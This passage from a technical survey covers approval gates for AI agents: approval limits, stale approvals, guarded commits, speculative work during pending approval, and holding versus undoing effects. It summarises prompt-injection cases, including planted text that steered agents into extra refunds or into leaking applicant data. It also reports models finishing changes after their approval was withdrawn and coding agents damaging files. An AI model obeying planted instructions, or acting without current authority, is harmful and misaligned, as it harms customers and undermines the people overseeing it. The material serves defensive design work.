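| Refund order | It is the latest order | Order number and amount |
| Send email | It will contain a receipt number | Address and receipt number |

A staff member who approves "refund the latest order" in advance doesn't know whether the order cost $6 or $6,000. They could instead approve limits, such as one refund to Dana Reyes of at most $50 within the next hour. When the call arrives, a gate at the refund tool compares the real values with those limits. If Dana's latest order is order 5180, for $45, the refund is within the limits, but if it is order 5172, for $60, the refund exceeds them.

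| Check at the refund tool | Order 5180, $45 | Order 5172, $60 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is Dana Reyes | Pass | Pass |
| The amount is at most $50 | Pass | Fail |
| The hour is not over | Pass | Pass |
| This approval has not paid for a refund before | Pass | Pass |
| Result | The refund runs without a pause | The gate holds the refund and asks a person |

The last check matters because a limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. Without it, the agent could make ten refunds of $50.

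Advance approval with limits doesn't always save time. If one job in five goes over its limit and each answer takes 30 minutes, the average wait is 36 minutes, because every job waits 30 minutes for the advance approval and a fifth of them wait another 30. Asking only at the refund, with the real order on the screen, takes 30 minutes. Advance approval is faster if the person is at their desk when the job starts and away later, or if the job has several sensitive actions that each depend on the one before. With four such actions, asking each time would take two hours.

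Limits also check only what somebody thought to include. If Dana Reyes's $45 order has a note that the shop has already refunded it, a second refund still passes every check in the table. Because the amount isn't the problem, a tighter limit wouldn't help.

### When an approval goes out of date

An approval can also become stale if the facts or the permission change before the agent acts. A staff member might approve a refund at noon and withdraw the approval at 12:10, while the agent's call is still waiting to run at 12:20.

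*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, if a user approved an OpenClaw command that ran a script, the approval still held after someone rewrote the script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval never covered, such as running an approved command in a different folder. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample shows that these failures happen in real products but not how common they are.

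Santos-Grueiro's remedy, CommitGate, checks authority at the commit, when an effect becomes real. An action needs at least one complete justification in which:

- the approval is still active
- the facts it relied on are still true
- any steps it depends on are complete
- the action is exactly the one the person approved
- nobody has cancelled the part of the job that requested it.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose Alice approves a refund while the order total is $60. The total then changes to $90, and Bob approves the new amount but later withdraws his approval. A system that checked separately for an active approval (Alice's) and one that matches the current total (Bob's) could pay $90, although no active approval covers that amount. Santos-Grueiro constructed cases like this as tests and didn't find any among the 17 flaws.

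To avoid the race that Stefan and Mitchell found in forwarders, the tool that performs the action must do the final check and the write as one indivisible step. If a different service stores the approvals, it can issue a single-use reservation for the exact action. Until it expires, the reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn, so a long expiry time brings back some of the original problem.

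#### Can the model notice the change itself?

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which the model finished the task without authority.

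| Model | No signal | With a notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.)

The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, which is encouraging for agents that work step by step. But in a pipelined chain, the model doesn't run between calls, so it can't act on one. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar gap in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. A person approved a write, the facts changed, and LangChain executed the write without running the model again. All 28 such writes went through without authority, and none did when CommitGate's checks were added.

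CommitGate's check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, whereas a person may take minutes or hours to answer.

Anyone who approves a chain in advance has to allow for the changes that the chain itself will make. In one of the LangChain results, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second was stale. Likewise, a refund may change an order's status to "refunded", and an email approved for the order's earlier version would then fail the check.

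### Which changes should cancel an approval?

A check that cancels approvals too readily creates needless waits. In *The Heart of Spritely*'s newspaper example, publication could fail if the article had changed at all since the teacher read it. That rule is sensible for an article, but an order record might change just because a colleague opened it and the software recorded the time of viewing.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. Just before each write, they made a change that either did or didn't make the write unsafe. They then compared several checks.

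| Check just before the write | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| This record has not changed | 80% | 0% |
| The stated conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions looks best, but only if the list of conditions is right. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the two stricter checks caught the three that changed the record.

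If a colleague adds the note about an earlier refund after the approval, the stricter checks would probably stop the new refund because the record has changed. A condition check would probably allow it, because the customer, the amount and the time limit are still fine, and the shop would pay twice. The shop could combine the two approaches by listing the changes it considers harmless, such as a new "last viewed" time, and asking for approval again after any other change.

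The harness should also save the record's version number when it reads the record, rather than rely on the model to copy it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When they used the harness's saved number, no decisions did. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably than the fairly small ones tested, but the harness already has the right number.

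### Making the action depend on the approval

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, go further and make the approval a record that the system must check before it can act. Many systems keep approvals in a separate screen or log, and a log entry that "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she saw or which action she meant. In a guarded commit, a small program called the commit adapter performs the irreversible action only if four conditions hold:

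1. **The run went through the right approval.** Every route through the plan to the action must include a suitable approval, and the system must have a record of the route that this run took.
2. **The rules and records match.** The decision must rest on the version of the rules and the set of earlier approval records that the system fixed when the job began.
3. **The item is the same.** A digital fingerprint of the item must match the one in the approval. Any later edit cancels the approval.
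4. **Any shortcut is valid.** If the system reuses an old decision, the context must match and the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority. If it applies an automatic rule instead, the rule's own checks must pass.

The third condition rules out a simple yes to "refund the latest order", because there is no order to fingerprint when the person approves. Approval by limits could still fit under the fourth condition as an automatic rule. Once the real order arrived, the system would check it against the limits and write a new approval record for order 5180 and $45. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't discuss such limits, but their rules work in much the same way.

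The design also requires that only the commit adapter hold the credential for the action, such as the key to the payment service. Otherwise the agent could make the refund directly and skip all four checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this problem to whoever deploys the system. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

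#### What the recorded decisions show

Nobody has tested guarded commits in a live system. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and reproduced the fingerprint of every item in the records. Their plan checker made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, some with a missing or unsuitable approval. These results show that the records are workable and the checker works on simple plans. They don't show whether an agent could get around the adapter, and none of the recorded cases included proof of a reviewer's authority.

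The replay does provide some evidence about automatic rules, and therefore about limits. One rule skipped human review of short, low-risk translations that passed checks on terms, length and structure. In about 63% of the skipped cases, the rule's decision differed from the human reviewer's original one. A keyword search linked about 14% of these disagreements to problems that the checks didn't cover, such as awkward wording, and left the rest unexplained. A different set-up for code review, which reused earlier decisions and skipped documentation-only changes, disagreed with reviewers in about 1% of skipped cases. A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, but the gap suggests that limits may work better when the checks cover what reviewers look for, which is easier with the amount of a refund than with the tone of an apology.

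### Can planted text add steps to a fixed plan?

Settling the plan first also helps protect against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, an order note might contain "Also refund order 4810." An agent that reads the note before choosing its next step might issue the refund. If the agent fixed its steps before reading the note, the note can't add another.

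Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The planning model never sees the data that the tools return.
3. If the program needs to understand a piece of text, it passes the text to a second model that can't use any tools.
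4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a rule about where values may go.

A pipelined refund chain gets similar protection for its steps, because the agent writes all four calls before it reads the order. This protection holds only if the agent hasn't already read planted text. Planted text in a customer's opening complaint could influence the whole plan, and the person approving it might then be the only safeguard.

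The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, and another was supposed to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, and the sending agent treated the summary as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's planning model never reads the data.

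Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it, and none succeeded with the separate channels. The benefit varied greatly by model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none did against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also makes agents less capable, because the planning model can't revise its plan based on results. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

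#### Plans with many branches

A fixed plan must cover everything that might happen, which can make it hard to review. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a computer screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. An employee can check a four-step refund plan, but few people would carefully read 40 branches for every job.

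Planted text can influence which branch the agent takes, though it can't add a new one. Foerster and colleagues call this influence branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent followed its plan for closing cookie notices and clicked the advertisement. One benefit of a pipelined chain having no built-in "if" is that there are no branches to steer.

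*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which checks each call against the limits for the plan's current branch. This check blocked 1,210 attacks that all succeeded without it. In 13 other cases, the harmful call used the same tool and arguments as the legitimate one, so the check couldn't distinguish them.

### Who supplies the amount?

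An attacker can still corrupt a value in a fixed plan without adding a step. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims in the evidence that the correct amount is $1,074.99. The plan calls for one refund and the agent makes one, so it has followed the plan even if the amount is wrong. A $1,000 limit on refunds would catch this claim but not a false claim of $950.

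Zhang and colleagues tested 90 such cases on five models, with several versions of the attack for each case.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent, which checks calls against a written policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT, which removes suspicious text and checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL, with rules about where values may come from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

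In a closer look at two of the models, Progent's and DRIFT's checks on calls blocked fewer than 10% of the corrupted calls, because the agent was using the right tool at the right point in the job. DRIFT's protection came mainly from removing text before the agent read it. CaMeL did much better because Zhang and colleagues required important values, such as the amount, to come from trusted fields. But with that requirement, it completed so few ordinary tasks that a shop could hardly use it. Newer models might lose less, since the strongest models lost less in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

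The refund chain can easily apply the same rule. Its third line is `refund(order)`, so the server takes the amount from the order record and the agent never writes a number. The person approving the plan sees a placeholder instead of the amount, but they can see where the amount will come from. They can approve "refund the total on the order record" and refuse a plan that takes the amount from the customer's message. This works as long as customers can't edit the order record.

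Some jobs have no trusted source for the value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. The time and place can come only from the email, which anyone could have written. Current defences ask the user to confirm the action in such cases, which brings back the pause and the tiring prompts that advance approval was meant to remove.

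## Can an agent work ahead on a private copy while approval is pending?

While an agent waits for a person's approval, it can run the steps that would follow approval on a private copy of its files. If the person says no, the agent throws the copy away. This is a form of speculation, which means guessing a future action or result and starting work before anyone has confirmed it.

Speculation and promise pipelining both send calls early. With a pipelined call, the agent has already decided to make the call and is missing only its input, while a speculative call is a guess that may turn out to be useless.

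| | Pipelined call | Speculative call |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent decided to make it? | Yes | Not yet |
| What fills in for a missing input? | A promise, which later resolves to the real value | A guessed value |
| When does it run? | When the real value exists | Immediately |
| What if the guess is wrong? | There is no guess | The system discards the result |

In the refund job, a speculative system might guess that Dana Reyes's latest order is 5172 and fetch its delivery record before the order lookup finishes. If the lookup returns order 5180, the system discards the record and has wasted only some computing time. A refund issued on a guessed order would be much harder to undo.

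### How TomasuLLM runs actions early

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied speculation to coding agents, which often wait minutes for a test suite or a build. In 212 recorded runs of very long programming jobs, tool calls took an average of 9,315 seconds per run. Running calls from the same model turn in parallel saved only 54 seconds, because the model issued most later calls only after reading earlier results.

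TomasuLLM keeps the main model in charge and adds two models that guess.

1. While the agent waits for a tool, a drafting model guesses the agent's next action.
2. The system makes a private copy of the workspace and runs the guessed action there. The copy stores only what changes, so making one can take less than a tenth of a second.
3. Another model guesses what the action will return, so the drafting model can guess a further action without waiting.
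4. The system records what each action read, returned and changed. The record includes files that the action looked for and didn't find.
5. When the main model requests its next action, the system looks for a matching guess. If there is one and its record passes the checks, the model gets the finished result. Otherwise the system runs the action normally.

The name refers to Tomasulo's algorithm of 1967, which lets a processor run instructions out of order. TomasuLLM also runs actions out of order, but it commits them in the order the main model requests them. Each early result has to pass four checks:

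- The main model has requested exactly this action.
- Everything the action read is still current, and any file it failed to find is still missing.
- The recorded result is intact, apart from details such as running time that vary between runs.
- The system can still apply the action's changes to the real workspace.

A guessed result never counts as evidence in these checks. If the system wrongly guesses that a test will pass, it can still commit the test's real result. It then discards only the later actions it drafted assuming the test would pass.

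Some actions have to wait even when the agent works on a copy. Suppose the agent will restart a web server and then test it. The system can copy the server's files, but not the server's state after the restart, which hasn't happened yet. So it prepares a copy for the test and runs the test only after the real restart.

Other calls, which Yu and colleagues call speculation barriers, never run early. They include calls with irreversible effects, calls whose reads or effects the system can't trace, guessed file edits and final submissions. The prototype can't trace remote services, so if the shop's tools ran on another server, none of the four calls in the refund job would run early.

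#### Speed, errors and cost

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average share of time spent in tools | Speed compared with the ordinary loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 1.31 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 1.35 times |
| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 1.27 times |

Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit in the ordinary loop. For these, the comparison uses the time TomasuLLM took to complete the same number of tool calls.

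The speedup depends on how much of its time a job spends in tools. If that fraction is f, hiding all the tool time makes the job at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so the limit is 1.14 times when f is 12%. SWE-Marathon tasks that spent less than 15% of their time in tools ran 1.07 times as fast on average, while those that spent more than 40% ran 1.60 times as fast.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 records of commit decisions and found no wrong acceptances, so the true error rate is probably below 0.075%. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that appeared after an early action had failed to find it, and the system caught all of them before commit. These results are strong evidence that working ahead is safe for files on a machine that the system controls. They don't cover payments or messages, because TomasuLLM never makes payments or sends messages early.

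Only 42% of the drafted actions that the system ran were accepted. To achieve the speedup, the drafting models used about 90% as much GPU time as the main model, which an operator could instead use to serve nearly one more user.

### What other systems keep from an early run

Speculative systems differ mainly in what they may keep. PASTE, described in *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), learns which tool calls tend to follow one another. For example, a research agent usually opens a page from its search results, so PASTE can fetch a likely page while the model is still deciding. This cut average task time by 48.5%. Yu and colleagues argue that systems like PASTE can safely keep only results without side effects. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) also allows early effects that a system can reverse or contain, and its method saved up to 20% of the time.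 AOSpec, described in *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), runs guessed actions in isolated copies and can keep their file changes only if the real workspace still matches the copy's starting state. It saved 11.8–32.5% in replays of recorded runs, with the largest savings for the fastest models.

| System | What it may keep |
|---|---|
| PASTE | Results of calls without side effects |
| Speculative Actions | Results, and effects that it can reverse or contain |
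| AOSpec | Results and file changes, if the action matches and the workspace has not changed |
| TomasuLLM | Results and file changes, if the action matches and nothing it read has changed |

Guesses about several actions in a row are rarely all correct. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, a system guessed one action correctly 20.9% of the time, three in a row 2.4%, and five in a row 1.2%. AOSpec therefore guesses a slow action several steps ahead without guessing the steps in between, which works only if those steps leave the workspace unchanged.

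*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) describes a riskier approach. A small model runs several steps ahead in a private copy. If the main model requests the first of these steps and they fit a familiar pattern, the system can accept the rest without checking each one with the main model. This cut the time by 18.6% on one customer-service benchmark, with no loss of accuracy. On AppWorld, another benchmark, it cut the time by 44.9% but completed 68 of 168 tasks instead of 70. Rules in the AppWorld version reject irreversible and unknown calls.

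That trade-off may be acceptable between two models, but it would be a poor basis for human approval, because approving the first action would also count as approving later ones that the person never saw.

### Treating an approval like a slow tool

For an agent, waiting for approval is like waiting for any other slow call. Ye and colleagues make this comparison explicitly and include human replies among the results that a system can guess. In their online-shop test, the system guessed what a customer would write next and which lookup calls it would need to make to answer. It predicted 22–38% of the calls correctly. Guessing took two to three seconds, while they estimated that a customer would take about 30 seconds to type a message.

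The system in *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also worked ahead while customers were replying. On customer-service tasks, it exactly predicted the next read-only call 12.7% of the time, and 19.9% once it could learn from earlier conversations. It runs a guessed call only if the tool is on a list of read-only actions.

Neither team separately reports how accurately its system predicted approvals. A yes or no should be much easier to predict than a customer's message, particularly if the approver usually says yes, but a reply such as "refund half" matches neither prediction.

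For an approval, working ahead would go like this:

1. The agent requests an action, and the gate holds it and asks a person.
2. The system makes a private copy and assumes, only inside that copy, that the person will say yes.
3. The agent prepares the next steps there and stops at anything irreversible.
4. If the person approves, the system runs the real action, checks that the prepared work still fits, and commits it.
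5. If the person refuses, the system discards the copy.

TomasuLLM's rule for guessed results would also work for approvals. The agent may start work on an assumed yes, but it must not commit that work until a person actually approves. The check in step 4 matters more when the agent is waiting for a person than for a tool, because an order is more likely to change during a three-hour wait than during a three-minute test.

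If h is the wait for approval and w is the time needed for later work that the agent can do in the copy, a yes at the end of the wait gives:

| | Time from request to finished work |
|---|---|
| Wait, then work | h + w |
| Work during the wait | The longer of h and w |

The saving is therefore the shorter of h and w. If the chance of a yes is p, the expected saving is p times that amount. After a refusal, the agent has wasted the same amount of work. (These figures ignore the time needed to make the copy and check the results.)

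### Systems that already run past a pending check

Programmers have used this approach with automatic security checks for years. *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, 2008) described a system called Speck. A program normally waits for a security check, such as a virus scan, to finish. Speck lets it continue while the check runs on another processor core.

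Speck holds back the program's network and screen output until the relevant checks pass. The program waits before any action that Speck can neither undo nor hold back. If a check fails, Speck reverses the program's changes to files and other programs, then shuts the program down. On an eight-core computer, Speck made a check for sensitive data 7.5 times as fast and virus scanning 2.8 times as fast.

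*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for AI workflows. A verifier, usually one or more further model calls, checks the output of error-prone steps, and later steps start while the verifier is still working. If it rejects the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on it and starts again from the corrected version.

| Benchmark | Average time saved until all steps have run | Average time saved until the answer is verified |
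|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions with several steps) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The right-hand column is the better guide for approvals, because an agent that has finished its work still can't commit it until the approver answers.

Sherlock starts only as many later steps as will fit into the verifier's expected running time, and it can stop earlier to limit wasted computing. If m is the chance that the verifier agrees with the original output, and C is the computing used by all the steps started early, the expected waste is (1 − m)C. If a person takes 30 minutes to approve a step, an agent could finish almost any short job in that time, so how far ahead it could work would usually depend on how many steps it could safely prepare.

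One feature of Sherlock would be unsafe for approvals. When the verifier revises an output, Sherlock sometimes keeps the later work if the old and new texts are similar enough. For code and mathematics it always starts again, because Ro and colleagues found that the similarity scores there were no better than chance. Text similarity is also unreliable for approval requests. "Refund $60 on order 5172" and "Refund $30 on order 5172" are almost identical as text, but an email prepared for one would be wrong for the other.

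### How much of the refund job can the agent prepare?

Suppose the agent has requested the $60 refund on order 5172, and the member of staff will take 30 minutes to answer.

| Next step | Can the agent do it during the wait? |
|---|---|
| Issue the refund | No, because this is what needs approval |
| Write the email | Yes, with a blank for the receipt number |
| Fill in the receipt number | No, because the refund creates it |
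| Send the email | No, because nobody can take it back |

The system could guess a receipt number, but the guess would almost certainly be wrong. If the payment company has a test system, that system might supply a sample number for checking the email's layout, but the sample must never reach the customer.

The agent can therefore prepare only the wording of the email. At the speeds assumed earlier, preparing it would cut the time the job needs after approval from 5.2 seconds to 2.2 seconds. That saves one model turn, or 3 seconds, in a job that takes more than half an hour.

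A pipelined chain gets the same saving without guessing, because the agent has already written its email. Speculation doesn't help with the refund job unless the agent has more work that doesn't depend on the receipt.

Working ahead is useful when a lot of slow, reversible work follows the approval. Suppose an agent wants to change the shop's product database and must then rebuild the website and test it, which takes 18 minutes. If the agent has a copy of the database, it can do all of this during a 30-minute wait for approval. The tested website is then ready when the answer arrives, instead of 18 minutes later. If staff approve nine such requests in ten, working ahead saves an average of 16.2 minutes per request.

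The saving could be larger if publishing the website needs its own approval. In the ordinary loop, the agent would wait 30 minutes, work for 18 and wait another 30, or 78 minutes in total. With a copy, it could ask for approval to publish after 18 minutes, while the first request was still open. If that answer also took 30 minutes, the job would finish after 48. The agent would have to state in the second request that it depends on the first, and if the database change were refused, both requests would have to be cancelled. This arrangement is inferred from how these systems work and has not been tested on any of them.

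### What throwing the copy away can't undo

Discarding a private copy undoes the changes made inside it but doesn't recall information the agent has already sent out. *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) describes an agent that continues through several web searches using guessed results and discards the later searches if a guess proves wrong. This saved up to 40% of the time in some settings. A wrong guess doesn't change the agent's final answer, but the search engine has already received the discarded queries.

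That hardly matters for an ordinary research question, but it does matter if a staff member is still deciding whether the agent may look up Dana Reyes on an outside website, because an early search would disclose her name before the decision. Likewise, if the approval is for access to a private folder, the agent must not read the folder while preparing its next steps. The model could repeat what it read even after the system deleted the copy, unless the system also removed that text from the model's input.

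Some reads also have side effects. Opening a single-use link can use it up, and some credit checks show up on a customer's record. A list of read-only tools, like the one Li and colleagues use, can miss such effects if whoever wrote it misjudged a tool. While an approval is pending, the safest rule is to let the agent use only data it may already read and to block network access from the copy. That prevents most leaks, but it also blocks many of the lookups that PASTE and SpecHop use to save time.

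Finished work might also influence the approver. A manager who sees a rebuilt and tested website may find it harder to refuse the database change than if the agent had done nothing yet. This is conjecture, since none of the experiments with these systems measured how prepared work affects a person's decision. The closest evidence is indirect. In the Waypoint experiment, a clearer display of the plan made developers more willing to approve it.

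Hiding the prepared work until the person has answered would remove some of this pressure, but it would also hide useful information. Testing a website may reveal a fault that the request didn't mention, and a system can run a command in a copy to gather evidence for its approver. A shop could test which effect is stronger by giving staff a mix of sound and faulty requests, showing the prepared work to only half the staff, and comparing how many faulty requests each group approved.

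## Should effects be held until approval or undone after a refusal?

An agent that works ahead on a private copy will eventually need to do something outside it, such as pay a refund or send an email. The system can hold that effect until a person approves it, or let it happen and undo it if the person objects. Either way, the agent keeps working instead of stopping to wait, as it would at an ordinary approval gate.

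### The case for acting first

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should usually judge what an agent has done instead of what it proposes to do, mainly because code is hard to understand by reading it. For instance, a shop manager might miss a mistake in a database command but would notice if half the product list disappeared. They also expect agents to deal more and more with other software, while people check only occasionally.

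GoEx, a system for running agents' actions, can undo some of them, for example by deleting a message that the agent posted in Slack. For actions that can't be undone, it limits the possible damage by restricting in advance what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

To undo an action on an outside service, GoEx looks for a matching reverse action in a table. If there is none, it has a language model write one and records whether the reversal worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake, which is tolerable for a Slack message but less so for a payment. Developers who want more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

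GoEx offers two ways to handle database changes. With reversal, a change takes effect immediately, and the model supplies a command that can reverse it later. With versioning, the database keeps the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change. Versioning guarantees a clean undo, but it is slower and other users may have to wait. Because versioning holds the change until approval, even GoEx relies on holding effects when a clean undo must be guaranteed.

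Patil and colleagues concede that acting first doesn't suit everything. Tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process. A refund is more like the audit report, because a $60 payment to Dana Reyes looks the same whether or not the shop owed her the money, so the reviewer has to read the order's history in either case. Patil and colleagues also argue for GoEx's design without testing whether people catch more mistakes after the fact.

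### What undo leaves behind

A compensation is an action that reverses an earlier one. In a saga, a pattern from 1987, each step of a long job has its own compensation. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. Cloudflare's Code Mode also undoes earlier actions when an application requests a rollback after a refusal.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

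- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever performs the undo can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

An email to a customer fails the last condition as soon as the customer reads it. A refund may fail the second, because the shop needs the customer or the bank to return the money once it has reached the customer's account.

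Undo can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files. A method that compared the saved copy with the current file removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line.

In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the other user's row. A check that only compared before and after would have reported success. These small tests used made-up data, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often. In the shop, restoring an old copy of the order record could erase a note that a colleague added during the wait.

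*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents working at the same time. Compensations can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected compensation failures at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 jobs left some effects in place. Their system, Atomix, flagged all 43. In another run of 600 jobs with flagging switched off, it reported 36 such jobs as clean.

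Acting first and undoing later also works only if somebody notices the mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of the harms whose outcome was known were at least partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a small mishap, so these figures probably overstate the usual damage.

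Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Holding effects in an outbox

Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, makes file changes in a private workspace and holds outside effects in an outbox. Each entry records where the effect would go, what it contains, which earlier results influenced it and whether the agent has permission for it. Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting effects together. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the effects. Otherwise, it discards both. If a rule requires a person's approval, the effect stays in the outbox until that person answers.

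Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. In one, a routine-looking helper command also wrote to the settings for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work.

| Protection | Caught before commit | Caught only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Stand-ins for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
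| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The result shows that holding effects can expose harm that isn't visible in any single call. But Chen and colleagues built the stand-ins and designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so the perfect score doesn't measure how much harm Cordon would miss in ordinary use.

Discarding held changes is also more reliable than undoing real ones. In 15 runs that each contained a bad step, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 runs.

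Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a preset policy approved every request. A real reviewer would take longer, but the agent could do other work in the meantime. Cordon can't hold effects it can't detect, such as those of an unsupported plug-in.

### Atomix's test with emails

Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones until the commit. It relies on a small piece of code for each tool, called an adapter, to label the tool's effects. If a job fails, Atomix compensates for the reversible actions it has already run.

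Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with jobs that mixed reversible actions with an email. They made each job abort for one of five reasons:

- A tool failed.
- The system had been trying several plans at once and chose a different one.
- Data that the agent had read changed before the commit.
- A check vetoed the commit.
- The job ran out of time.

The experiment tested each of seven methods in 500 trials, 100 for each of five causes, to see whether it would let out an email that should never have been sent. The methods included Atomix and a version of Atomix with the wrong label on the email.

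| Method | What it does | Emails that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Sends the email at once | 500 |
| Compensation | Acts, then tries to reverse the action after an abort | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | Restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again | 200 |
| Try, confirm, cancel | Prepares the action, then confirms or cancels it | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | Holds the email under a rule written for that tool | 0 |
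| Atomix | Holds the email until commit | 0 |
| Atomix with the wrong label | Fails to apply the gate to the email | 300 |

Compensation failed because no later action can unsend an email. Atomix leaked no emails, so its true leak rate under these conditions is below about 0.74%. Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails in a separate set of trials, which shows that Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. Two older methods matched Atomix but needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

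Compensation leaked every time under four of the five causes, but never after a veto, the cause most like a person's refusal. The veto probably arrived before the email went out, so there was nothing to undo. That result doesn't support acting before approval, because any refusal would then come after the action. An email sent before the reviewer refuses can't be recalled, just as one sent before a tool fails can't be.

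#### What the gate depends on

With the wrong label, 60% of the invalid emails were sent. Labelling tools correctly is hard. Sufi reviewed labels for 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The approved rating matched the draft label for only 75 tools and was more cautious for 67. A single reviewer with AI suggestions can't establish which label was right, but the disagreement is large for a system whose safety depends on labels. Waghmare and Sufi sensibly default to treating a call as irreversible when they can't classify it.

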